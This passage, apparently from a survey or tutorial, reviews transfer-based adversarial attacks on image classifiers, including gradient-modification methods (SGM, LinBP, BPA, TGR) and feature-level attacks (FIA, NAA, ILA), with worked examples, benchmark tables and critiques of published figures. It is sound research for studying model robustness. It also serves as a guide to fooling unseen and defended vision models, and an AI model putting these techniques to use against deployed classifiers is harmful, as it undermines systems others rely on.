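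VGG-19 has no skip connections, so the benefit can't depend on the target sharing them with the surrogate. SGM assumes only that gradients from long chains of layers are more specific to one model than gradients from short chains. Wang, Mo and colleagues apply the same assumption to Inception-v3, which has no skip connections but has parallel paths of different lengths. They multiply the gradient by γ once for every convolution on a path. They set γ to 0.6, so a path with one convolution keeps 60% of its weight and a path with three keeps about 22%. Against VGG-16, this raised the success rate of the plain iterated attack from 29.7% to 45.4%. SGM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, raised it from 45.0% to 58.7%.

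Their two largest gains look like mistakes, though. Adding SGM to the plain attack on ResNet-50 apparently raises success on ResNet-152 from 54.5% to 99.98%, yet adding it to much stronger attacks gives at most 97.3% on the same target. With ViT-B as the surrogate, adding SGM to a feature-based attack seems to raise success on ConViT-B from 9.0% to 58.4%, but the table lists identical success rates on every target for a different combination of methods a few rows down. The other gains are smaller and follow a consistent pattern.

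### Ignoring the ReLUs

In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) began with Goodfellow's hypothesis that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave too much like linear functions. If so, a more linear surrogate should produce more transferable examples. They tested this by removing the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. With a budget of about 8, I-FGSM's success rate against a wide ResNet rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, but FGSM's fell from 39.5% to 28.7%.

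A plausible cause of the mixed result is that removing ReLUs makes the surrogate less accurate. Guo and colleagues argue that an inaccurate surrogate has gradients unlike those of the targets. Retraining the altered network for a suitable number of epochs raised the two success rates to 91.4% and 55.4%.

Their method, linear backpropagation (LinBP), gets almost the same benefit without retraining (91.6% and 55.6%). It computes the forward pass as usual, so the predictions don't change, and then runs the backward pass as if the later ReLUs were not there. For two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, ordinary backpropagation multiplies by $W_1 M W_2$, where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. LinBP omits $M$ and multiplies by $W_1 W_2$.

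In a residual block, leaving out $M$ usually makes the branch's gradient larger relative to the skip connection's, which is the opposite of what SGM does. LinBP therefore multiplies the branch by

$$\alpha = \frac{\|W_1 M W_2\|_2}{\|W_1 W_2\|_2},$$

which restores its normal size and leaves only its direction changed.

### Why a wrong gradient can work better

Take a network with one pixel $x$, two hidden units and the loss

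$$L = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-3).$$

At $x = 1$ the first unit receives 2 and is on, while the second receives −1 and is off. The true gradient through the second unit is 4 × 0 × 2 = 0, but LinBP calculates 4 × 1 × 2 = 8. The first unit adds −2 in both cases, so the true gradient is −2 and the LinBP gradient is +6. An attack that uses LinBP therefore brightens the pixel, when following the true gradient would darken it.

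| Size of the move | Change in the loss if the pixel gets darker | Change in the loss if it gets brighter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +4 | +8 |

The true gradient gives the better direction for a small move, but LinBP gives the better one for a large move because the second unit switches on at $x = 1.5$ and then raises the loss faster than the first unit lowers it. The true gradient doesn't reflect this because it depends only on how the loss changes immediately around the current image.

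Attacks with a budget of 8 or 16 make fairly large moves, and LinBP finds a better direction for such moves even on the surrogate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Guo and colleagues, ordinary FGSM fooled the VGG-19 surrogate on 66.7% of images, and FGSM with LinBP fooled it on 92.5%. So part of LinBP's advantage is unrelated to transfer.

The example also suggests why LinBP could help on a different model. If the target has the same two units, except that its second unit computes $2x - 1.5$, that unit is already on at $x = 1$ and the target's true gradient is +6. LinBP calculates the same value on the surrogate, while the surrogate's own gradient has the wrong sign. If many targets resemble the surrogate but have slightly different thresholds, the right factor for a ReLU in the backward pass is the share of those models in which the unit is on. Ordinary backpropagation uses 0 or 1 depending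 on whether the unit is on in the surrogate, and LinBP uses 1 for every unit in the later layers.

That estimate is crude for units far below their threshold in nearly every model, which is probably why a good choice of layers matters. Guo and colleagues found that LinBP's success varies with the layer where the linear part of the backward pass begins. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) also calls LinBP sensitive to this choice. The paper tested examples from all 16 positions in a VGG-19 surrogate on six target models and used the two best positions for its comparison. This favors LinBP, because an attacker without access to the target could not choose positions this way.

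### Smooth derivatives

A smooth function can replace the ReLU's abrupt change from 0 to 1 with something in between. The intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA) uses softplus, whose derivative is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta u}}.$$

The derivative of softplus equals the average derivative of many ReLUs whose thresholds vary around the surrogate's according to a logistic distribution of scale 1/β. With β = 15, the value in the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, softplus passes 18% of the gradient through a unit whose input is −0.1 but almost none through one whose input is −1, so it restores the gradient only for units that are barely off.

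IAA also scales the residual branches, as SGM does, and uses an automated search to choose β and scaling factors that align the attack's gradient with the direction in which an image becomes less typical of its class. The reasoning is that classifiers are unreliable on images unlike their training data, so moving an image in that direction should mislead many models at once. Wang, Mo and colleagues also use this alignment to justify SGM. They prove that some γ below 1 aligns the gradient at least as well as ordinary backpropagation does, but only for an image of two pixels, a network of one residual block and certain conditions on the block's derivatives. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect that 0.5 or 0.6 is the right value for ResNet-50.

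Unlike SGM and LinBP, IAA changes the forward pass as well, so its surrogate makes different predictions from the original network.

The backward propagation attack (BPA) goes back to changing derivatives only. According to Wang and colleagues, it replaces the derivative of ReLU with that of SiLU, a smooth function defined as $u/(1+e^{-u})$. The SiLU derivative is 0.5 at zero, 0.26 at −0.5 and 0.07 at −1. (Below about −1.3 it becomes slightly negative, so a unit that is well off passes back a weak gradient with the opposite sign.)

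In the one-pixel example, BPA's gradient at $x = 1$ is about −1.6, which has the same sign as the true gradient because the second unit is still some way below its threshold. At $x = 1.4$, where that unit's input is −0.2, BPA's gradient is about +1.0, while the true gradient is still −2. BPA's gradient reflects the unit's effect before the unit switches on, but LinBP's does so from further below the threshold.

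BPA also changes max-pooling, a layer that outputs the largest value in each small window of a feature map. The true gradient goes entirely to the largest value, however close the others are. BPA instead divides the gradient using a softmax function, which gives each value $v_i$ a share proportional to $e^{v_i}$. If a window holds 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0, the shares are about 44%, 40%, 10% and 6%. This again relies on an assumption about near misses, that the 1.9 could easily have been the maximum in another model. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, but it is near the input, and every gradient passes through it to reach the pixels.

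### Results with a ResNet-50 surrogate

All the scores below come from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which runs each of the four methods with momentum for ten steps. PiT is a transformer, and HGD is a denoising defence.

| Attack | Printed average | Average over the 12 targets | VGG-16 | PiT | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 57.9% | 22.5% | 17.9% |
| SGM | 46.5% | 42.1% | 73.2% | 33.5% | 25.3% |
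| LinBP | 46.6% | 42.1% | 87.7% | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| IAA | 48.1% | 43.7% | 81.7% | 30.1% | 26.8% |
| BPA | 66.5% | 64.0% | 96.9% | 50.2% | 76.3% |

SGM and LinBP have the same average, but their results differ by target. LinBP adds 30 points to momentum's success on VGG-16 and almost nothing on PiT, while SGM helps moderately on both. This fits the idea that LinBP relies on the target having similar units with slightly different thresholds, which is more likely among CNNs. SGM's assumption about path length is less specific.

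The average tie between SGM and LinBP also depends on the short run. Guo and colleagues ran 300 steps on ImageNet without momentum and with a budget of about 13. Average success on five other CNNs was 38.6% for I-FGSM, 52.1% for SGM and 75.5% for LinBP, even though SGM used the best of nine decay factors. Zhao and colleagues ran 50 steps, also without momentum, and success on Inception-v3 was 55.4% for SGM and 82.8% for LinBP, compared with 45.9% and 47.5% at ten steps. LinBP seems to need more steps than SGM to show its full effect, although momentum could also account for part of the difference.

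SGM and LinBP overlap to some extent. On the five CNNs, SGM adds 13.5 points to I-FGSM but only 3.4 to LinBP. At a budget of about 8, where there is more room for improvement, it adds 9.9 and 5.8 points respectively.

BPA's average success rate over the twelve targets is 22 points above LinBP's and close to GRA's 65.4%, although BPA needs only one gradient per step and GRA needs 21. BPA's largest advantage over LinBP is on HGD, where its success rate is almost four times as high. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of BPA's smoother ReLU from that of its smoother max-pooling. IAA also smooths the ReLU but scores far lower, so the max-pooling change may matter a good deal. Running BPA with each change alone would show how much each contributes.

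### Vision transformers

A transformer block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small fully connected network, and each has its own skip connection. SGM therefore applies directly, with one factor of γ for the attention branch and another for the MLP. The benefit is modest. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that, with ViT-B as the surrogate, SGM raised the plain attack's success rate from 16.3% to 21.0% on VGG-16 and from 17.1% to 22.7% on ConViT-B.

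Attention offers other places to intervene. For each patch, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from all the patches. In matrix form, the output is $Z = AV$, where $V$ holds the vectors, called values, and $A$ holds the weights. Both depend on the layer's input, so a small change in the input affects the output in two ways:

$$dZ = A\,dV + dA\,V.$$

The Pay No Attention and PatchOut attack (PNAPA) treats the attention weights $A$ as constants in the backward pass, so it keeps the term $A\,dV$, which comes from changes in the values $V$, and drops $dA\,V$. Suppose a patch's output averages the values 3 and 1 with equal weights, and a score $s$ controls the balance through a sigmoid. Raising $s$ slightly would increase the output by half as much, because more weight would go to the 3. PNAPA ignores that effect and uses only the changes in the values. The implicit assumption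 is that transformers differ more in how they weight the patches than in what they extract from them. PatchOut is a separate technique that randomly drops some patches from the perturbation.

Token gradient regularisation (TGR) keeps the attention gradient, but scales down the gradients that leave the attention and MLP layers and sets the most extreme entries to zero. If four tokens (the vectors that represent patches inside the network) have gradients of 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 4.0 for the same feature, the fourth dominates the update in ordinary backpropagation. Zeroing that entry removes its influence in this layer, though the skip connection still carries some gradient to the same patch. TGR is based on the assumption that extreme gradients are more likely than moderate ones to reflect peculiarities of the surrogate.

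Adaptive token tuning (ATT) replaces fixed scaling with scaling that adjusts to each layer's gradients, again to reduce their variance. It also uses a mask based on the image's content to discard some patches, and truncates token gradients to weaken the effect of attention.

Virtual dense connection (VDC) adds connections between distant layers instead of suppressing paths. These connections exist only in the backward pass, so gradients from deeper attention maps and MLPs can reach earlier layers without passing through everything in between. Like SGM, VDC increases the influence of short paths.

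For examples made on ViT, ResNet-50 becomes one of the 12 targets.

| Attack | Printed average | Average over the 12 targets | VGG-16 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNAPA | 53.6% | 50.1% | 69.3% | 64.2% |
| VDC | 59.3% | 55.9% | 74.2% | 73.8% |
| TGR | 61.7% | 58.6% | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| FPR | 62.1% | 59.0% | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| ATT | 63.9% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| LL2S | 75.6% | 73.6% | 90.1% | 92.7% |

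ATT's small lead over TGR comes mostly from other transformers. It is 6.5 points ahead on Swin and slightly behind on VGG-16. By contrast, forward propagation refinement (FPR), from 2025, does better on CNNs and worse on transformers. FPR weakens some gradients in the backward pass, but it also changes the forward pass by varying the attention maps and combining current token vectors with those from earlier steps.

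LL2S has by far the highest average and takes this approach further. It makes attention sparser, shuffles the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) and adds extra tokens, among other changes. The best result for transformers in this benchmark therefore comes from varying the surrogate's computation rather than correcting its gradient.

Wang and colleagues don't include a plain momentum attack on ViT, so the table ranks the methods without showing how much any of them improves on that baseline. Wang, Mo and colleagues compare TGR with a plain attack on ViT-B. The plain attack fooled VGG-16 on 16.3% of images and the transformer TNT-S on 26.0%, compared with 26.0% and 39.5% for TGR, although some of that gain could come from momentum. Adding SGM to TGR raised the success rate by another 4.4 points on VGG-16 but only 1.6 on TNT-S.

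### Accuracy, interpretability and transfer

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a good surrogate is also a good classifier, as one might expect if these methods improve transfer by making the surrogate more representative of other models. They used six versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates and DenseNet-121 as the target. Besides accuracy, they measured interpretability with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a prediction. The interpretability score in the table is the share of images on which the model becomes more confident in the correct label when given only the highlighted region. Output difference is a statistical distance between the surrogate's outputs and those of DenseNet-121.

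| Surrogate | Transfer success | Accuracy | Interpretability | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% | 100.0% | 37.4% | 14.8 |
| SGM | 90.3% | 100.0% | 37.4% | 14.8 |
| LinBP | 98.1% | 100.0% | 37.4% | 14.8 |
| DSM | 95.7% | 97.6% | 41.0% | 15.9 |
| RFA | 99.1% | 96.4% | 33.8% | 16.0 |
| IAA | 99.5% | 34.9% | 4.4% | 22.4 |

(The dark surrogate model, DSM, learns from another network's soft predictions, and RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate. The original scores 100% because the test uses only images that it classifies correctly.)

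The table only weakly supports the clear negative correlation that Zhao and colleagues see between transfer and the other properties. Across the six surrogates, the correlation between transfer and accuracy is about −0.40. Without IAA it is about −0.57, but the other five surrogates differ by less than 4 points in accuracy. DSM is more interpretable than the original by this measure, yet it transfers 16 points better.

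The rows for SGM and LinBP provide little evidence on the question either way. Zhao and colleagues report that they applied both changes to the forward pass too, so that they could affect accuracy and interpretability. But all the measured properties match the original's to one decimal place. That is hard to believe for a network with shrunken residual branches or missing ReLUs, given how much accuracy Guo and colleagues lost by removing ReLUs from VGG-19. The forward change may not have taken effect in these measurements, since changing only the backward pass would leave accuracy the same.

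SGM's transfer figure is also in doubt. It is 90.3% here but 79.1% in the main results of the same evaluation, for the same surrogate, target and budget, and Zhao and colleagues don't comment on the difference. The other five figures are the same in both tables. Modifying the forward pass can't easily explain the mismatch, because LinBP received the same modification and scores 98.1% in both.

The lower number is probably wrong. In the main results, SGM beats the plain attack by 10 to 12 points on VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ViT, but trails it by half a point on DenseNet-121. A score of 90.3% would put SGM 10.7 points ahead there, in line with the other targets. SGM also leads by 16 points on DenseNet-121 at a budget of 8, which makes a deficit at a budget of 16 implausible.

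IAA is by far the least accurate surrogate and has the outputs least like DenseNet-121's, yet it transfers best, so an inaccurate surrogate does not always have unhelpful gradients. Removing ReLUs from VGG-19 damaged the network without optimizing its gradients, whereas IAA's search reduces accuracy to align the gradient better. An attack needs a direction that raises the loss on other models, and a network can apparently provide one even when it is no longer a useful classifier.

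## Attacks that destroy intermediate features

Feature-destroying attacks define their loss on a feature map, usually from the middle of the surrogate, instead of on the class scores. The goal is still to make other models give a wrong label, but the method is indirect: it distorts the surrogate's intermediate features.

### Why attack a middle layer

The usual reason for attacking intermediate features, given by Zhao and colleagues, is that information in the last layer is often specific to one model, while intermediate features are more generic, so damage to them should carry over to other models. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation of where the model-specific information comes from. During training, a classifier uses any signal that improves its accuracy, including patterns too faint for people to see. It therefore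 learns "noisy" features alongside features of the object, and different models may learn different noisy features. An attack on the class scores can succeed by changing only these noisy features, and the resulting image will not fool a model that never learned them.

If the loss is defined on layer k, its gradient passes back only through the layers up to k, so the later layers can influence the perturbation only through any weights the attack takes from them.

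Distorting a feature map doesn't guarantee a wrong label, even on the surrogate. When Wang, Guo and colleagues used Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled it on 99.3% of images. Their own attack on a middle layer fooled it on 89.2%, and two earlier feature attacks fooled it on 77% to 78%.

### Distance losses

The simplest feature loss is the distance between the feature maps of the original and the altered image:

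$$D(x^{adv}) = \|f_k(x^{adv}) - f_k(x)\|_2,$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the feature map of layer k. The attack makes $D$ as large as it can. The neural representation distortion method (NRDM, 2018) does exactly this at one layer.

Transferable adversarial perturbations (TAP), from the same year, maximises the distance $D$ at all layers and adds the ordinary classification loss and a term that favours smooth perturbations. The classification loss is useful from the first step, where $D$ gives no direction because it is zero at the original image and grows whichever way the features move. An attack that uses only $D$ has to alter the image in some other way first.

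The intermediate level attack (ILA, 2019) avoids this problem by starting from a finished adversarial example. An ordinary attack produces an image $x^0$, which changes the feature map by $v = f_k(x^0) - f_k(x)$. The second stage then pushes the features further in roughly the same direction. The version that Zhao and colleagues tested does this with a projection loss, which amounts to maximising

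$$v \cdot \left(f_k(x^{adv}) - f_k(x)\right).$$

The feature disruptive attack (FDA, 2019) compares each activation with the mean over all channels at the same position in the feature map, then lowers activations above the mean and raises those below it. This assumes that strong activations support the correct label and weak ones don't. Wang, Guo and colleagues object that this criterion can't exclude model-specific information, since a strong activation may well be noisy.

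### FIA: weighting each activation by its importance

The feature importance-aware attack (FIA), which Wang, Guo and colleagues introduced, gives every activation a weight and then lowers the weighted sum. The weights come from gradients. Let $l_y(x)$ be the logit of the correct label, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The raw importance of the activations in layer k is

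$$\Delta_k(x) = \frac{\partial\, l_y(x)}{\partial f_k(x)}.$$

A positive entry means that raising the activation would support the correct label, and a negative entry means that it would count against it.

Raw gradients are noisy, with large values even in regions of the image away from the object. FIA therefore averages them over N masked copies of the image. Each mask $M_n$ sets every pixel to zero with probability $p_d$ and leaves it alone otherwise:

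$$\bar\Delta_k = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta_k(x \odot M_n),$$

where $C$ is the length of the summed vector. Dropping random pixels disturbs fine detail but keeps the object's shape and general texture. Gradients that depend on the object should therefore stay much the same from copy to copy, while the others fluctuate and cancel out. Wang, Guo and colleagues use 30 copies, with $p_d = 0.3$ against ordinary models and 0.1 against adversarially trained ones.

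The attack then minimises the score

$$S(x^{adv}) = \sum \bar\Delta_k \odot f_k(x^{adv}),$$

which lowers activations with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. It follows MI-FGSM's rule, with $S$ in place of the classification loss and a minus sign in front of the step. The constant $C$ has no effect on the finished image, because each step divides the gradient by its own size anyway.

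FIA computes its weights once, from masked copies of the original image, and keeps them for all ten steps. It therefore needs only 30 backward passes from the output down to layer k and ten from layer k down to the pixels, while GRA needs 210 passes through the whole network.

Because FIA keeps its weights fixed, it in effect replaces everything above layer k with a linear function whose slopes are averages over masked images. This resembles LinBP, which treats the later ReLUs as linear in the backward pass. If the weights were instead the raw gradient at the original image, FIA's first step would be identical to that of an ordinary attack on the correct label's logit. The ordinary attack would then recompute the influence of the later layers at every step, while FIA would keep using its first estimate.

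### Three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations (2, 1, 3) and importances (0.6, −0.3, 0.1). The FIA score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Change A lowers the third activation by 2. Change B lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1.

| | Activations | Distance from the original | FIA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 3) | 0 | 1.2 |
| Change A | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.0 |
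| Change B | (1, 2, 3) | 1.41 | 0.3 |

A distance loss prefers A, because A moves the features further. FIA prefers B by a wide margin, because A spends its whole effort on a neuron that hardly affects the correct label. (If the attack measured distance by adding up absolute changes, A and B would tie at 2.)

A also scores higher than B under FDA. If the three neurons are the channels at one position, their mean is 2, so FDA rewards lowering the third activation and raising the second, and it ignores the first. Its loss, the logarithm of the second activation divided by the third, rises from −1.10 to 0 under A and only to −0.41 under B. The third neuron is the most active but the least important, and FDA's loss does not account for importance.

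ILA's choice between A and B depends on the ordinary attack in its first stage. Suppose that attack changed the activations by (−0.5, 0.5, −0.2). The projection is then 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B, so ILA prefers B, as FIA does. Wang, Guo and colleagues say that earlier feature attacks distort features indiscriminately. This is right for NRDM but not quite right for ILA, because ILA's first attack gives every activation a signed weight. ILA's loss has the same form as FIA's, with $-v$ in place of the importances.

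The example also shows why FIA averages gradients over masked copies. Suppose the third neuron has a gradient of 0.9 on the unmasked image but 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1 on three masked copies, which average 0.1. If the neuron's weight were its raw gradient, A would lower the score by 1.8 and B by 0.9, so the attack would choose A. The variation across the masked copies shows that the neuron's importance is unstable. FIA assumes that unstable features are the ones other models lack, but masking can't test this because every copy goes through the same surrogate.

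### NAA: attributing the output to neurons

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that saturation distorts the importances FIA assigns to neurons. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, but a small change in an essential neuron may have no effect. Suppose a neuron has activation $y$ and the output is $\min(y, 1)$. At $y = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient gives the neuron no importance, even though removing it would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Masking may not help, because if it lowers the activation no further than 1.4, the slope is still 0 in every masked copy.

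Their neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) follows the neuron along a path instead. The path starts at a black image $x'$ and gradually brightens it into the original:

$$x_\alpha = x' + \alpha(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Let $F$ be the model's output for the image. Adding up the effect of every pixel along the path gives the total attribution

$$A = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(x').$$

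The output for a black image is close to zero, so $A$ is close to $F(x)$. By the chain rule, the same total can be divided among the neurons of a layer. Neuron j receives

$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_\alpha)\,\frac{d y_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

which is the neuron's influence on the output at each point of the path multiplied by how fast its activation is changing there. The shares of all the neurons add up to $A$, a property called completeness. In the saturated example, the activation rises evenly from 0 to 2 and the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The attribution is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole output.

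To compute the integral, NAA samples $n = 30$ images $x_m = x' + \frac{m}{n}(x - x')$ along the path. Zhang, Wu and colleagues write $dy_j/d\alpha$ as a sum over pixels and estimate that computing it for every neuron would take nearly a million gradient operations per sampled image. They avoid this by assuming that the two factors are uncorrelated along the path, which lets them replace the average of the products with the product of the averages:

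$$A_j \approx (y_j - y'_j)\cdot IA_j, \qquad IA_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m).$$

Here $y'_j$ is the neuron's activation for the black image, and $IA_j$ is the integrated attention. Computing $IA_j$ takes one backward pass for each sampled image.

The approximation assumes that the two factors are uncorrelated because one depends on the layers after the neuron and the other on the layers before it. But both change with the brightness of the same image, so they can easily be correlated. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 in the first half of the path, where its gradient is 0.1, and stays constant in the second half, where its gradient is 0.5. The exact attribution is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, but the approximation uses the average gradient and gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With errors like this, the attributions are no longer guaranteed to add up to the output. This guarantee,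 called completeness, was the main argument for the method.

The shortcut also seems unnecessary. The sum over pixels is just the rate at which the activation changes along the path, and the attack could estimate that from the activations of successive images:

$$A_j \approx \sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m)\left[y_j(x_m) - y_j(x_{m-1})\right].$$

This uses the same 30 backward passes. It would also let researchers test another claim by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, that assuming independence improves transfer because a correlation between the earlier and later layers would be specific to the surrogate. None of their ablations compares the two versions.

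### Positive and negative neurons

Minimising the sum of the attributions lowers the positive ones and makes the negative ones more negative. To find out which matters more, Zhang, Wu and colleagues defined a weighted version:

$$WA = \sum_{A_j \ge 0} f_p(A_j) \;-\; \gamma\sum_{A_j < 0} f_n(-A_j).$$

The factor γ sets the weight of the negative neurons, and the functions $f_p$ and $f_n$ can emphasise large or small attributions. During the attack, $IA_j$ stays fixed and $y_j$ is the current activation for the altered image.

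In the three-neuron example, if the black image gives activations of zero, the attributions are (1.2, −0.3, 0.3), and change B turns them into (0.6, −0.6, 0.3). With γ = 1 and no transformation, the sum falls by 0.9, of which 0.3 comes from raising the second neuron's activation. With γ = 0, raising that activation would not lower the sum.

In tests by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, success rose as γ increased to 1 and fell beyond it. They also tried combinations of logarithm, square root, linear, square and exponential functions, and linear functions for both signs worked best. They conclude that neurons should be treated equally, regardless of sign or size. But with γ = 1 and linear functions, $WA$ is the sum of the attributions, so these results contradict their statement that minimising $WA$ works better in practice than minimising the plain sum.

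Since $y'_j$ is a constant, minimising the plain sum $\sum_j (y_j - y'_j)\,IA_j$ is the same as minimising $\sum_j IA_j\, y_j$, which is FIA's score with different weights. In this form, NAA and FIA differ mainly in the images over which they average the gradient. According to Wang and colleagues, the later random patch attack (RPA) averages the gradient over images with masked patches of various sizes instead of masked single pixels, and uses the result as the weights in FIA.

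| Attack | Source of the weight on each activation |
|---|---|
| ILA | Change caused by a first attack, with the sign reversed |
| FIA | Average gradient over copies with random pixels masked |
| NAA | Average gradient over darkened copies |
| RPA | Average gradient over copies with random patches masked |

(NAA's copies may contain some noise as well, because Zhang, Wu and colleagues base their implementation on SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy images.)

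### What the original experiments found

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. They used four surrogate models (Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-152 and VGG-16) and twelve target models, five of them adversarially trained. They report that FIA outperformed rival attacks by an average of 9.5 percentage points on ordinary models and 12.8 on adversarially trained ones.

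The first figure depends on which attacks FIA is compared with. The paper's table of ordinary models has 24 pairs of a surrogate and a different target. FIA outperforms the strongest competing attack in 23 of them, and its average gain across all 24 is about 6.4 points. Compared with MI-FGSM alone, the average gain is about 25 points.

NRDM attacks a middle layer without FIA's weights, so its results help separate the effect of the layer from that of the weights. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NRDM does better than MI-FGSM on five of the six unseen ordinary models, but with VGG-16 as the surrogate, it does worse on all six. For example, examples made with VGG-16 fool Inception-v3 on 80.3% of images with MI-FGSM, 73.6% with NRDM and 95.7% with FIA. Attacking a middle layer therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer, and most of FIA's gain seems to come from its weights.

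In an ablation, Wang, Guo and colleagues compared three losses on the same features: one unweighted, one weighted by the raw gradient and one weighted by the averaged gradient. The last performed best by a large margin in every case. This is good evidence that averaging helps, but it doesn't show that the average picks out features of the object. Averaging also smooths the surrogate, and smoothing helps even attacks that use no feature maps.

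Some of the choices in these experiments would be hard for a real attacker to make. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose a drop probability of 0.3 or 0.1 after testing values from 0.1 to 0.5 on four of the target models, and the better value depends on whether the target is adversarially trained. They also chose each surrogate's layer by comparing results, then ran NRDM and FDA on the same layers, which may not suit those attacks as well as they suit FIA.

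FIA's success against adversarially trained models varies a lot with the surrogate. With VGG-16, it fools an adversarially trained Inception-v3 on 87.8% of images, compared with 64.3% for MI-FGSM. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it fools an ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, the hardest to fool of the five adversarially trained models, on only 23.5%, slightly less than the patch-wise attack (26.2%). VGG-16 was the best surrogate for FIA overall. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that larger networks give the attack a larger search space, which makes poor local optima harder to avoid.

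Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested NAA with the same budget and number of steps on 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. Their surrogates were Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 v2. NAA beat FIA in every transfer test in their main table, by an average of about 3 points on ordinary targets and a reported 10.5 points on five adversarially trained ones. When both attacks also used input augmentation, NAA's success rate against seven other defences averaged 57.9%, compared with 52.0% for FIA.

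NAA's large gain over FIA on adversarially trained models may partly reflect a weak baseline. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured an average of 39.4% for FIA on those five models, while the FIA paper reports 43.8%. If the higher figure is right, NAA's lead shrinks from 12 points to under 8. The two papers used different images, which could explain the gap, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues may also have failed to lower FIA's drop probability to 0.1 for these targets.

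Importance weights from gradients don't always beat FDA's cruder rule. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that FDA did slightly better than FIA in three of the twelve transfer tests on ordinary models, though never better than NAA.

### A comparison on equal terms

Zhao and colleagues ran five feature attacks on ResNet-50 for 50 steps each, including the activation attack (AA), which pulls an image's features towards those of an image from another class. All figures are success rates in percent.

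| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| AA | 61.8 | 64.1 | 43.5 | 26.1 |
| TAP | 77.0 | 77.6 | 50.3 | 28.0 |
| ILA | 94.5 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 38.3 |
| NAA | 96.7 | 95.3 | 85.0 | 55.0 |
| FIA | 97.5 | 97.1 | 88.4 | 61.8 |

The two attacks with gradient-based importances score highest. ILA, which gets its weights from an earlier attack, scores well above TAP and AA. Zhao and colleagues attribute the results of ILA and TAP to the classification loss, which AA doesn't use. But TAP scores far below ILA despite using the same loss, so ILA's signed direction probably matters more.

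NAA's advantage over FIA disappears here. At a budget of 16, FIA leads on all four targets, by almost 7 points on ViT. At a budget of 8, FIA is slightly ahead on the first two targets, while NAA is ahead on Inception-v3 (59.9% against 58.4%) and ViT (28.4% against 26.2%). The two sets of weights seem about equally good, and which attack does better depends on the setting.

Neither attack is very effective against a more strongly defended model. On an adversarially trained network that already misclassifies 22.2% of clean images, FIA has a success rate of 25.1% and NAA 24.8%. The much higher rates in the original papers come from tests on older adversarially trained Inception models, which MI-FGSM can also fool fairly often.

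Feature attacks also affect which wrong labels the target models output. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks and input augmentation spread the errors evenly over many classes, while the other kinds of attack concentrated them in fewer. The most frequent labels were usually for richly textured things, such as "brain coral" and "jigsaw puzzle". If feature attacks only erased evidence of the object, we would not expect the errors to concentrate in such classes. FIA and NAA also raise activations with negative weights, so they may add texture as well as remove features.

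### Which layer to attack

In all the layer comparisons, attacks transfer best when they target layers before the end of the network. On ResNet-50, whose blocks form four stages (conv2_x to conv5_x), Zhao and colleagues always got the best transfer from conv3_x and much worse transfer from conv5_x. They suggest that conv3_x captures more meaningful features than the layers before it, and that the last stage is too complex and too specific to the model.

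Zhang, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Inception-v3 and also measured success on the surrogate. Attacks on the deep layers fooled the surrogate most often, but attacks on the layers Mix4a and Mix5b transferred best. Layers close to the output control the surrogate's label more directly, so an attacker who chose a layer by its success on the surrogate would pick one that transfers less well.

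The best layers to attack are only loosely in the middle of the network. FIA attacks VGG-16 at the seventh of its 13 convolutional layers and ResNet-152 at the end of its second stage (conv3_x), but it attacks Inception-v3 at Mixed_5b, the first of 11 mixed blocks. An attacker can easily find the best layer with target models to test on, but without them these choices are only a rough guide to a new architecture, because the best layer's distance from the input and from the output varies between models.

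### Two evaluations that disagree about FIA

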